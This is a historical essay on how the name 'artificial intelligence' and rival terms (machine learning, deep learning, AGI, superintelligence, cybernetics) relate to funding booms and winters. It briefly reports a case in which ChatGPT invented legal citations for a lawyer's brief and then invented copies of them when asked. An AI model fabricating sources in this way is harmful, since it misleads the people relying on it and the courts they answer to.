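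The modest name "expert system" clearly gave its users no protection when the systems disappointed them. It named a product, and people had little reason to discuss it once the product stopped selling. "Artificial intelligence" also named a university subject, whose courses, textbooks and professors did not depend on sales, so the survival of that name doesn't mean that a bold name is safer.

Haigh's comparison with relational databases, which store information in linked tables, supports the same conclusion. Relational databases also began as a bold idea that many people doubted. Researchers built impressive prototypes, start-ups with close ties to universities sold the software, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. But ordinary companies could learn to run a database, while most struggled to find or train people who could maintain an expert system.

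In South Korea, Haigh reports, funding for AI and publications about it rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, while funding and opinion were turning against it in America. He relies on a study by Y. Shin whose title links this "spring" to Hangul, the Korean alphabet, so local needs may have mattered more than the fortunes of American start-ups. Because South Korea had its own language and funders, its experience can't establish what effect the name had elsewhere, but it does show that AI's loss of favour in the United States and Britain didn't spread everywhere the subject was studied.

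## From machine learning back to artificial intelligence, 1980 to 2026

Even before the expert-system companies failed, some of the techniques behind today's AI came from people who did not use the name. In 1972, while ARPA was funding speech recognition as artificial intelligence, IBM set up its own speech recognition group. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that people at IBM did not think of this work as AI.

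Frederick Jelinek took over the group in its first year. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), he recalled that IBM was worried its customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, so somebody suggested speech recognition, which would use a lot more.

### Speech recognition as guesswork

Jelinek had trained in information theory, and he treated speech as a message that passes through a noisy channel. The recogniser receives a sound A and has to guess the words W that the speaker had in mind. It picks the words for which this product is largest:

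P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability of the sound if the speaker said those words. The second is the probability that anyone would say them. Suppose a sound fits "send the male" slightly better than "send the mail", with scores of 5 and 4. If "send the mail" is a hundred times as common in office letters, its product is 80 times as large, so the recogniser chooses "mail".

The group estimated the second factor by counting words in text. If "your earliest" appears 200 times and "convenience" follows it 150 times, the probability of "convenience" after those two words is 0.75. But many valid sequences of three words never appear in the text, and a recogniser that gave them a probability of zero could never choose them. So the group took a weighted average of the estimates from three-word sequences, two-word sequences and single words. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.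 If a word never followed a certain pair, but followed the pair's second word 2 per cent of the time and made up 0.1 per cent of the text, its probability after that pair is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061.

None of this required rules of grammar. One of the linguists on loan to the group promised to "just make a little grammar", but Jelinek says he never did. The method needed a great deal of text, which was hard to find in digital form. The historian Xiaochang Li explains in *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that IBM had enough text because of a federal antitrust case. IBM's keypunch operators had typed more than 100,000 pages of testimony onto punched cards, and the speech group reused them as a training text of about 100 million words.

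By 1984 IBM's system could recognise 5,000 words if speakers paused between words and had first trained it on their own voice. Jelinek said it worked in essentially real time, but Haigh writes that processing each sentence took a mainframe all night. They may be describing different versions.

The group called its estimate of P(W) the "language model", which is where today's "large language models" get their name. The name was modest, since it referred only to estimating how likely a string of words was.

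James and Janet Baker worked on speech recognition both under the AI label and outside it. As students at Carnegie Mellon, they built Dragon for ARPA's programme. It used hidden Markov models, which treat a word as a chain of unseen states that produce sounds with certain probabilities. Jelinek thought Dragon was clearly the best system in the programme. IBM then hired the Bakers into a group that used the same kind of model but didn't call it AI. IBM's text and computers probably helped the method more than the absence of the name did.

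In 1987 Jelinek's group began using the same formula for translation, with a French sentence in place of the sound. The system learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in English and French. A conference rejected the first results. The reviewer pointed out that Warren Weaver, the Rockefeller official who later doubted McCarthy's request, had suggested a statistical approach by 1949, and said that everyone had recognised it as a mistake by 1950. The reviewer added that "the crude force of computers is not science". This was an objection to the method itself, so a different name would hardly have helped. Statistical methods nonetheless entered the mainstream of language research by about 1992.

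### Machine learning as a branch of AI

In 1980 Jaime Carbonell, Ryszard Michalski and Tom Mitchell held a workshop at Carnegie Mellon on "machine learning", a name that had been in print since 1953 and that Samuel had made better known in 1959. *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* (Mitchell, 2026) includes an interview with Tom Dietterich, who attended as a student and remembered about thirty people and "probably thirty completely different talks". He and Mitchell both thought the best was Ross Quinlan's, on a program that learned decision trees, which classify a case through a series of questions about it. Quinlan had written the program after Donald Michie challenged a class at Stanford to predict the winner of a simple chess endgame.

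The community started a journal, *Machine Learning*, in 1986. In its first editorial, *On Machine Learning*, Langley (1986) wrote that the field's name had "the same benefits and problems as the term 'artificial intelligence'", and that both names were here to stay. He said machine learning shared AI's bias towards symbols and was much closer to AI than to pattern recognition. So the name did not yet mark a break with AI, though it set a more specific expectation that a system would improve with experience.

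At first nobody had a standard way to check this. According to Dietterich, researchers in 1980 believed that each learning problem had a right answer, usually a particular logical expression. They considered a program wrong if it found a different expression that fitted the examples equally well. They had no settled idea of testing a program on separate data.

### Measured error instead of demonstrations

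A program that memorises 1,000 examples will classify all of them correctly but may be useless on the next one. In a second editorial, *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, Langley (1988) therefore recommended training a program on one set of examples and testing it on another, with both sets chosen at random and no examples in common. He also recommended comparing programs with a very simple method. If 90 per cent of cases belong to one class, a program can score 90 per cent by always naming that class, so 91 per cent is unimpressive, whereas 69 per cent is a good score if 30 per cent of the labels are wrong.

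A score on a separate test set was a different kind of evidence from a demonstration. Winograd's program could hold an impressive conversation about blocks, but that didn't show how often it would fail with a stranger's sentences. John McDermott corrected XCON's rules and reran the same 50 orders, so its perfect score didn't show how often it would fail with new ones. A separate test set gives the maker less chance to choose the cases or correct the program to fit them, and it lets researchers compare programs that work in different ways.

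Researchers soon had shared data for such comparisons. *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a machine learning textbook, credits David Aha, then a graduate student, with creating a repository of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, that anyone could download. In 2006, Drummond complained in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* that papers at the major conferences typically needed a large experimental section with many tables of results.

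The standard also changed who could join. Langley (1997) recalled in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems* that in 1986 most of the community mainly accepted methods that learned logical rules or decision trees. Ten years later it accepted neural networks, probabilistic methods and anything else that improved with experience. In 1973, by contrast, the organisers of the main AI conference had turned away work on pattern recognition because of its subject.

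Langley regretted part of the result. He thought machine learning researchers had lost interest in building complete intelligent agents, partly because the Irvine data made experiments on simple classification so easy. Drummond thought researchers were tuning their methods to familiar datasets and neglecting qualities they couldn't measure, such as how easily a person could understand a program's decisions. Reusing test data also weakens the guarantee against memorising. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that statisticians wanted test sets locked in a vault, but machine learning researchers reused them.

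### Did the separate name help?

There is a good argument that the name "machine learning" encouraged researchers to test their programs experimentally. Langley observed in 1988 that most definitions of learning involve improved performance, so a researcher who claims that a machine has learned has to say what improved. "Intelligence" doesn't suggest any particular measurement. Machine learning researchers also had their own journal, whose editors could ask for experiments without first persuading the rest of AI.

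But the community had used the name for eight years before Langley's second editorial, and the same standard was spreading in speech and language research, which went by other names. It spread there mainly because of funding. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that Charles Wayne of DARPA restarted funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation, and that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time. In the late 1980s DARPA adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, in which competing groups work on the same data and are ranked by an agreed measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces many of the framework's principles to earlier work in pattern recognition, Bill Highleyman's 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters.

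Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered the earlier DARPA money as "patient", with no deliverables, and said that groups showed their work through "toy" demonstrations. One summed up the agency under Anthony Tether, its director from 2001, as "show me the metrics". The separate name probably made it easier for the machine learning community to adopt the standard, but DARPA's demand for results better explains why the standard spread so widely.

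### Back-propagation and "deep learning"

Neural networks benefited from this standard, but only after researchers found a way to train more than one layer, which Widrow and the Minos group had failed to do. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* on one such method, back-propagation. Hinton told Mitchell that several groups had invented it before, and that his own contribution was to help show that it could learn useful representations.

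Back-propagation replaces on-off units with units whose output varies smoothly, so a small change in any weight usually changes the error only a little. It works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it.

In a very small example, an input of 1 passes through a weight of 0.5 to a middle unit and then through a weight of 2 to the output unit. Both units pass on whatever they receive, so the output is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1, but it should be 2. Raising the second weight by a small amount raises the output by half that amount, because the middle unit's signal is 0.5. Raising the first weight raises the output by twice the amount, because the second weight doubles the effect. So the method changes the first weight four times as much as the second, say by 0.2 and 0.05, without needing a target output for the middle unit.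 The weights become 0.7 and 2.05, and the output rises to 1.435.

Hinton's example used 112 facts about family trees, each with three terms, such as two people and their relationship. He trained a network on 104 of them to predict the third term from the first two, and tested it on the other eight. He compares this with today's language models, which predict the next word from the words before it.

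The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, now called NeurIPS, began in 1987 and gave this work a venue outside the main AI conferences. Practical uses followed, including a Bell Labs system for reading handwritten digits, which the manufacturer NCR built into its cheque-reading machines in 1996.

Yet "neural network" lost its appeal even at this conference. Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt of Microsoft wrote in 2003 that the organisers had noticed that submissions for 2000 were less likely to be accepted if their titles contained "neural networks" and more likely if they named certain newer statistical methods. This is unusually direct evidence about a name, but it is only a correlation. Reviewers may have disliked the words, or the newer methods may have produced better papers.

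"Deep learning" came into wider use from about 2006, when Hinton and colleagues in Toronto showed how to train a network with many layers by first training it one layer at a time. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. The name also implied, as "machine learning" did not, that a program could work out for itself which features of the data mattered. Samuel had to write all 38 features of his checkers program by hand.

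Yann LeCun, who had worked on the Bell Labs system, later joked that he, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had started a "conspiracy" to revive interest in this kind of learning. Still, the older vocabulary did not put off every funder. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported the group through a programme called "Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception".

The results soon mattered more than the name. Haigh, drawing on the journalist Cade Metz, describes how Hinton and two students went to Microsoft in 2009 and within a few months matched a speech system the company had been developing for more than a decade. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition for recognising photographs. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses about 15 per cent of the time, compared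 with about 26 per cent for the runner-up. Researchers sceptical of neural networks could not easily dismiss such a gap on a shared test.

### The return of the old name

Even then, few machine learning researchers wanted to call their work artificial intelligence. Haigh attributes this to the lingering stigma of the AI winter and the continued dominance of symbolic research in the AI associations. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee, but few were interested.

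Neil Lawrence (2024), in *The Atomic Human*, dates the change to 8 December 2013. During that year's NeurIPS meeting in Nevada, Facebook invited him and a few others to Mark Zuckerberg's penthouse suite to hear about its new laboratory. LeCun, the laboratory's head, announced that it would be "focused on advancing AI". This surprised Lawrence, who had known LeCun for fifteen years, because machine learning researchers associated the term with people who had "heavily over-promised and considerably under-delivered". He wondered whether LeCun wanted to take advantage of AI's hold on the public imagination.

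Lawrence was writing about ten years later, but the names of company laboratories support his account. Facebook called its lab Facebook AI Research. Baidu, the Chinese search company, opened an Institute of Deep Learning in January 2013 and a Silicon Valley AI Lab in 2014. Google renamed its research division Google AI in 2018. IBM had already promoted its quiz-playing system Watson as AI in 2011, so the penthouse meeting better marks when neural network researchers began to accept the name for themselves than when companies first went back to it.

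The wording in books changed more slowly. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh uses Google's book counts to show that "machine learning" rose steeply during the 2010s and overtook both "artificial intelligence" and "computer science". Wooldridge wrote in a 2021 book that many machine learning experts would be surprised, and possibly irritated, to see their work labeled "AI". Haigh thinks this was already out of date when the book appeared. So the name "AI" returned in company laboratories from about 2013 and had become normal across the field by the early 2020s.

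Haigh's explanation is that "machine learning" sounds technical, whereas everyone knows artificial intelligence from films and games. Using the name "AI" therefore meant promising the public a kind of machine they already imagined. This seems right about the publicity, but the name can't explain why the techniques succeeded, because they had already worked under other names.

Haigh also argues that the name leads people to expect abilities that language models lack. His example is Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who submitted a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side objected, Schwartz asked ChatGPT for copies, and it invented those too. The name may have contributed, but a program that answers every question fluently and confidently could mislead people under any name.

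By 2026, "AI" had become the usual word for the product and "machine learning" for the way people make it. Tom Mitchell introduced his lecture by asking how "these amazing AI systems" had come about, and answered that people had tried for fifty years to write intelligent programs by hand before finding it easier to train them with machine learning.

### From "AGI" to "superintelligence"

While "artificial intelligence" was out of favour, a few people who still wanted a machine with the breadth of a human mind looked for another name. Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. The paper was about the dangers of new military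 technology, and the phrase did not catch on.

Shane Legg suggested the same words independently in about 2002, when Ben Goertzel, his former employer, needed a title for a collection of essays. The book came out in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. The word "general" distinguished its subject from programs that did one thing well, which by then made up most of AI. Goertzel doubted that Google was building such a general system, and explained why in his essay *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007). He quoted the company's co-founder Larry Page, who wanted a search engine that would understand everything in the world but said only that "some people could call that artificial intelligence".

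Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Haigh credits him with popularising the term AGI. Haigh calls AGI a revival of AI's early dream, and the term has since been applied to that early work as well. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes the early days of AI as full of grand claims about "solving artificial general intelligence", although nobody used that phrase at the time.

When AGI became a company goal, its meaning changed again. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Gubrud had compared machines with the brain as well as with workers, but this definition covers only economic work, so a system could meet it without thinking in anything like a human way. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that he preferred "powerful AI" because "AGI" was imprecise and had gathered too much hype and science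 fiction.

"Superintelligence" is a more ambitious term than either. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Companies later began using the word to name businesses and research groups. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. That summer Meta, formerly Facebook, brought its AI work together as Meta Superintelligence Labs, which included the laboratory LeCun had launched. Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in November.

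One likely reason for the change is that a company that says it is close to AGI needs a more distant goal to recruit and raise money for. Critics used the same word in a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The statement, signed by Hinton, Bengio and many others, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported doing so.

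The word "superintelligence" is already losing its precision. Bostrom defined it as a machine that outperforms people at almost everything. In July 2025, Zuckerberg used "personal superintelligence" to describe what was mostly a very good assistant, one that would help people reach their own goals, make things and be better friends.

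## Did the names cause the booms and winters?

Companies that put "AI" or "superintelligence" in the name of a laboratory presumably expect it to bring them money, recruits or attention. A stronger claim is that the name "artificial intelligence" helped cause the field's booms and winters. That argument has four premises:

1. The name raised expectations beyond what the techniques could do.
2. Funders acted on those expectations.
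3. When the techniques disappointed people, support fell for everything under the name.
4. A plainer name would have made the swings smaller.

Researchers can raise expectations under any name, by making forecasts or talking to reporters. So the fact that people expected too much of AI and later lost patience doesn't show that the name had an effect of its own.

### Marketing, branding and McCarthy's reply

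In her 2026 encyclopaedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender writes that AI was "a marketing term" even in the Dartmouth proposal. McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name that would cover their varied problems and appeal to a funder. Bender thinks the name still serves this purpose. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess and match photographs of faces have little in common, but a shared name makes them look like one technology that can learn almost anything. Chatbots add to the effect because people tend to imagine a mind behind fluent text, and a company selling something quite different can create the same impression by calling its product AI.

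Researchers can test this mechanism by checking whether people expect more of a program when somebody calls it AI. Bender's description of the technologies as separate, purpose-built systems was more accurate ten years ago than it is now, when one language model can translate, write programs and answer questions about medicine.

Bender reports the usual explanation for the winters, that researchers promised too much. She adds that work on particular tasks continued during the winters, often without the AI name. If so, researchers could stop using the name when its reputation was damaged, and their work did not always suffer with it.

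Thomas Haigh also treats AI as something people sell. In his 2023 lecture *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*, he says he doesn't mean "brand" as an insult, since every discipline is one in a sense. AI is unusual because its name reveals so little about its methods. Researchers used the name to sell projects to agencies and degree programmes to students, and later to sell start-ups to investors. A brand also lets buyers judge a thing by its name without examining it, so a small program with limited aims could pass as a step towards a thinking machine.

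Haigh compares AI with the names used in business computing. IBM introduced "electronic data processing" in the mid-1950s. "Management information systems" followed in 1959, and its promoters promised a "totally integrated" system that would instantly give every manager all the firm's information. Most such names eventually lost their appeal because people linked them with failure or because they sounded old. The popularity of "cashless society" followed a pattern more like AI's, with bursts in the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s. Haigh suggests that vagueness may have helped, because the phrase describes the future only by what it will lack.

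This would help explain why AI has had more than one boom, but it would also count against the view that a plainer name would have served the field better. Haigh notes on the page for his *AI History Project* that the name also had the support of an established university subject.

McCarthy thought a field should take its name from its long-term goal. In *The Dartmouth Conference* he wrote that the importance of doing so eventually "became generally accepted". He didn't develop the argument, but there is a good case for it. In 1956 nobody knew which technique would work, and the techniques have changed much more since then than the goal has. Other fields have made the same choice. In *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, the science policy scholars Rip and Voß (2013) give the example of "ageing research", which refers to a problem that worries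 governments, whereas the older name "biogerontology" refers to a discipline.

The drawback of a distant goal is that nobody can measure progress toward it, so people tend to rely on forecasts instead. McCarthy himself made such a forecast in 1968. According to the biography *John McCarthy (1927-2011)*, he expected a computer to take the world chess title by 1978, staked $1,000 on it against David Levy, a chess master, and had to pay. The biography also calls it ironic that a man with "little use for puffery" became best known for "choosing a brand name".

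### How the argument fits the cases

| Name | Promise | Main funder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Useful translations from Russian | US government agencies | Most American funding stopped for about twenty years |
| Complex information processing | Machines that could do any job in an organisation | US Air Force and Navy, then ARPA | The forecasts failed, but funding continued |
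| Perceptron | A machine that would walk, talk and be conscious | US Navy | Lost support during the 1960s |
| Artificial intelligence, to 1980 | Machines with the abilities of the human mind | ARPA; in Britain, the Science Research Council | Serious cuts in Britain and at some American laboratories, while interest grew |
| Expert systems | Programs as good as a specialist at a narrow task | Companies, investors and governments | The market shrank in the late 1980s |
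| Statistical speech recognition | Fewer errors | IBM, later DARPA | Became a standard method |

Some of the largest promises came from people who did not use the name "artificial intelligence". In 1960, when Simon still called his work complex information processing, he predicted that machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than twenty-five years. He also forecast that researchers would duplicate the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information within ten years. Haigh quotes both predictions. The Navy's perceptron publicity was just as extravagant. The name "artificial intelligence" may have added to these expectations, but people also promised too much without it.

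Haigh uses the science-fiction associations of the name "artificial intelligence" to explain its return in the 2010s. Those associations may also have contributed to earlier booms. They plausibly influenced newspaper readers and perhaps investors, but are less likely to have influenced the officials at Rockefeller and ARPA who paid for the early research.

The name also plays a small part in McCarthy's account of the funding. In *The Question of Artificial Intelligence* he wrote that AI research in Europe long depended on "crumbs left by the more established sciences". Young researchers there couldn't start projects themselves, and the heads of laboratories had often made their reputations in other fields. A new American agency with new money can account for the difference between Europe and the United States, but the name can't, because Europeans could also use "artificial intelligence".

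The best evidence that disappointment with one kind of work spread to other work under the same name comes from Britain. Lighthill counted the failure of machine translation against AI, and ten years later British academics or officials avoided the name by calling the subject "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Elsewhere the damage was less consistent. The AI interest group SIGART nearly tripled its membership in the five years after Lighthill's report, and AI research in universities survived the collapse of the expert-system companies. Support could also end without a failure, as when DARPA declined to continue its speech programme after Harpy had met the target.

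The effect of the name is harder to judge for neural networks. They gained their own conference in 1987, just as attendance at AI conferences was falling. Their separate name may have protected them from the disappointment with expert systems. But back-propagation was also a good reason to support the work, regardless of its name.

### Soviet cybernetics

In January 1950, five years before the Dartmouth proposal, *Time* magazine put a computer, the Harvard Mark III, on its cover with the question "Can Man Build a Superman?" Soviet journalists were looking for American follies to attack, and in May Boris Agapov, the science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, wrote a scornful article about the American public's fascination with such machines. In *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*, the historian Slava Gerovitch (2015) uses the episode to introduce his account of how the Soviet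 authorities soon changed their minds.

In the 1950s, Soviet critics called cybernetics a reactionary pseudoscience and a weapon of imperialist ideology. Gerovitch recounts in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* that after Stalin's death, people began to see it as an innocent victim of political oppression, and its supporters turned it into a movement to reform Soviet science. By the early 1960s, they were hailing it as "science in the service of communism".

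The word "cybernetics" covered far more in the Soviet Union than it ever did in the United States. Under a Council on Cybernetics, which Gerovitch calls an institutional "umbrella", physiologists studied the brain as a subject of technology, and linguists moved from machine translation to the theory of language. Biologists described genes as "units of hereditary information", which helped genetics, a science Stalin's government had suppressed.

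Soviet researchers also did work that Americans called AI. In 1965 McCarthy challenged a group at a Moscow physics institute to play its chess program against his by telegraph. Neither program played very well, according to McCarthy's biography, but the Russian one won. McCarthy credited the win to Russian strength in chess rather than in computer science.

The Soviet promises were at least as large as the American ones. In October 1961, just in time for a Communist Party congress, a group of mathematicians, economists, linguists and computer specialists published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. The collection offered a wide variety of applications, according to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*. Viktor Glushkov had the most ambitious plan of the period, which was to help run the whole Soviet economy by computer. New East Digital Archive puts his proposed network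 at some 20,000 mainframes, connected to hundreds of regional centres that would send data to a central processor. The Soviet Union never built it. By the end of the 1960s, in Gerovitch's account, cybernetics had become a shallow fashion.

Soviet cybernetics is good evidence that a field can go through inflated hopes and disappointment without calling itself artificial intelligence. The word "cybernetics" doesn't imply intelligence, so the field's ambition must have come from elsewhere. Scientists needed the Communist Party's approval, and the Party wanted science to prove that communism worked.

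Names may still have had some effect. In the Soviet Union, "cybernetics" went from a term of abuse to an official slogan in about ten years, and it then gave geneticists and linguists a respectable way to describe their work. But the word became powerful because the politics had changed. The comparison with the United States is also seriously limited, because the Soviet state controlled both research money and the press. A word that officials had banned or approved could matter much more there than any title on an American grant application.

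### What a label does to share prices

Economists have measured the effect of a fashionable name more directly. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, many companies added "dotcom" to their names. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied how their shares performed. They calculated each share's abnormal return, the part of its gain that a benchmark doesn't explain. If the benchmark suggests a 3 per cent rise and a renamed company's shares rise 77 per cent, the abnormal return is 74 per cent.

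That was roughly the average effect Cooper and colleagues found over the ten days surrounding the announcement. It was similar for companies with a lot of internet business and companies with very little. They called the gain permanent because they found no later correction to the effect of the announcement, but it didn't protect anyone from the crash in internet shares that began in 2000.

*What's in a name.com?* (Lee, 2001) also found that prices and trading rose after such announcements, but the reaction was significantly larger when the company also made other strategic changes, so investors weren't responding only to the new name. Both results can be right, because a company that already does business online may not be announcing anything new.

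In a later summary of this research, Rau writes that investors in hot markets buy companies with even a vague connection to the hot industry. Internet shares were already popular when the companies changed their names, which limits what the studies can show about AI. They measure what a name was worth during a boom and can't show that a name started one.

The finding probably applies well to AI start-ups in the 1980s and today, because their investors also have to decide quickly about technology that many of them can't judge. It applies less well to research agencies. A programme officer can read the proposal and consult specialists, and doesn't profit if other people get excited about the same word next week. But the officer may still have to defend the choice to people who know only the title.

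### What a label does to expectations

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues changed only the name of a system and measured what people thought of it. In their first experiment, 397 participants, mostly British, each saw one of ten terms with no description of what the system did. They rated statements about the system, including some about its competence, such as that it had "great capabilities".

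In the second experiment, 622 participants read a few lines in which a system either assigned maintenance work in a factory or judged a call-centre worker from recordings of his calls. Within each scenario, only the system's name changed, though some participants read about a human manager instead.

| Term | Competence (out of 5) | Trust to judge a worker (out of 7) | Trust to assign work (out of 7) |
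|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Machine learning | 3.69 | not tested | not tested |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Human manager | not tested | 4.61 | 5.38 |

"Artificial intelligence" suggested more competence than "machine learning" or "statistical model", but no more than "computer program", possibly in part because participants found "computer program" much more familiar. So a plain name doesn't necessarily lower expectations, though a technical one can.

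People were also more likely to attribute human qualities such as intentions to "artificial intelligence" than to a "computer program". The average ratings were 2.39 and 1.76 on a five-point scale, so people tended to disagree that the system had such qualities under either name.

The results for trust complicate the argument about hype. When the system judged a worker, "artificial intelligence" got the lowest trust of any term, and "sophisticated statistical model" got the highest. When the system assigned factory work, "sophisticated statistical model" got the lowest. A name that suggests great ability can make people more suspicious of a system if they already dislike what it is used for. The task mattered more than the name. Trust in "artificial intelligence" differed by nearly two and a half points between the two tasks, while the largest difference between two names for the same task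 was about 1.2 points.

Langer and colleagues also asked people whether the system could do thirteen jobs better than a human, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The system's name made no significant difference to their answers. The researchers suggest that the comparison with a human may have led people to treat every term as simply "not a human". Still, the label failed to raise expectations on the question closest to what AI's promoters were promising.

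These experiments are strong evidence that a label can change a first impression, but weak evidence about research funding. The participants had almost no information except the name, and Langer and colleagues expect that facts about a system's performance would reduce the effect. The participants also spent no money, and they rated the terms in about 2021, after decades of films and news stories about AI, so we can't infer from their reactions what "artificial intelligence" suggested to an official in 1955.

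The NeurIPS organisers' observation about "neural networks" in paper titles is still the closest evidence about scientists judging other scientists, but it was only a correlation.

### When the money comes first

A name can also spread during a boom because people adopt it once money is available. Langer and colleagues cite a 2019 news report that 40 per cent of Europe's "AI startups" did not use AI. Rip and Voß describe researchers who relabelled existing work as sustainability research solely to qualify for funding. Anyone who counted the projects with such a label would see it spread as funding grew, and might wrongly conclude that the label had attracted the funding.

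Nanotechnology is an unusually clear case of research that came before its name was widely used. Rip and Voß trace the word to 1974, but for many years most of the scientists whose work it could describe were happy to call themselves chemists or materials scientists. Two physicists won a Nobel Prize in 1986 for the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image single atoms. People now consider the microscope a landmark of nanotechnology, but neither the prize announcement nor the winners' lecture used the word.

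Then scientists and officials began looking for something they could promote together. In 1999 the chemist Richard Smalley told a congressional committee that the country needed someone bold enough to "put a flag in the ground" for nanotechnology. McCarthy had used nearly the same image to describe his choice of name. President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative early the next year, and its supporters promised a third industrial revolution.

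Other governments joined what Rip and Voß call a funding race. Research centres put "nanotechnology" in their names, as some had begun to do before the initiative. Publishers had launched 18 journals in the field by 1998 and 165 by 2010. Major innovations came more slowly, and venture capitalists began to withdraw after the early enthusiasm.

Rip and Voß call "nanotechnology" an umbrella term, a name that connects many kinds of research with something that governments or the public want. Scientists use it to offer a package of work, and officials use it to justify a budget. The term becomes powerful when both sides settle on it, as they did in 2000 with the US National Nanotechnology Initiative. The name alone can't have produced the money, because it had already existed for 26 years. But the initiative gave scientists and officials a reason to organise around the name, so cause and effect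 ran in both directions.

American AI followed a similar order. McCarthy's term "artificial intelligence" was about seven years old when ARPA opened its computing office, which had its own reasons to pay for the research. Much later, Facebook and other companies returned to the term after neural networks began winning competitions. In both periods the term existed before the large sums arrived, but it spread most when there was already something to fund or sell.

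Once funding is tied to a name, how people define that name can affect who gets the money. Eric Drexler had promoted nanotechnology since the 1980s as a way to build things molecule by molecule. When the field was defined for the new programmes, the scientists who now led it dismissed his plan as science fiction, and he lost the argument over what the word meant. AI's leaders drew a similar boundary in 1973, when their main conference stopped accepting papers on pattern recognition.

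A broad name can also protect work that would be hard to fund on its own. By the early 1970s the Stanford AI Lab housed a computer music project and a drawing program that the lab's students used to design a new computer. According to McCarthy's biography, Vint Cerf's work at Stanford on the rules that let networks join to form the internet came under the same DARPA contract as the lab. None of this was an obvious step towards artificial intelligence, so the vagueness that critics regard as a marketing trick also gave researchers some freedom in what they worked on.

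### Would a plainer name have helped?

The cases give little support to the idea that plain names lead to milder booms and winters. Machine translation had one of the plainest names in computing and suffered one of the longest losses of support. "Expert systems" was meant to be more modest than "artificial intelligence", but it fell out of use faster. Speech recognition also had a plain name and did better in the end, but it had two other advantages, a measurable error rate and IBM's sustained support.

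One reason may be that a plain name makes failure easier to see. Officials who pay for machine translation can read the translation. If they decide it isn't worth the cost, researchers can't easily say that the real subject was something else. AI researchers, by contrast, could move from general problem-solving to expert systems and later to neural networks without giving up the field's goal. This made it harder to hold the field to its promises, but it probably also helped the field survive when one technique failed.

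A failed promise doesn't always damage the name attached to it. Rip and Voß describe Kornelia Konrad's research on the "information superhighway", a popular phrase in the early 1990s for the networks that were expected to soon connect everyone. Governments and cities invested in projects under that name, and when the projects failed, they blamed the circumstances of each project and invested in more. The failures cast doubt on the whole promise only if people chose to interpret them that way.

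A plainer name would still have made it harder for a property developer to think that a computer could hold everything a person knew, and it might have discouraged a few investors in the 1980s. But Simon and McCarthy used different names for the field and made the same chess forecast, and both got the date wrong. They could have avoided that mistake by not giving a date, without renaming the field.

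## What the history of names means for AI forecasts

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The address, written with Allen Newell, contained the four predictions most often cited as early AI hype. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) gave all four a deadline of ten years. Simon's 1960 claim about human work in organisations had a longer deadline.

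| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | True by 2026 at the latest |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | 1967 | Not true |
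| Machines will be technically able to take over every human function in organisations | Well before 1985 | Not true |

Only the chess prediction has a date that everybody accepts. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match, 30 years late.

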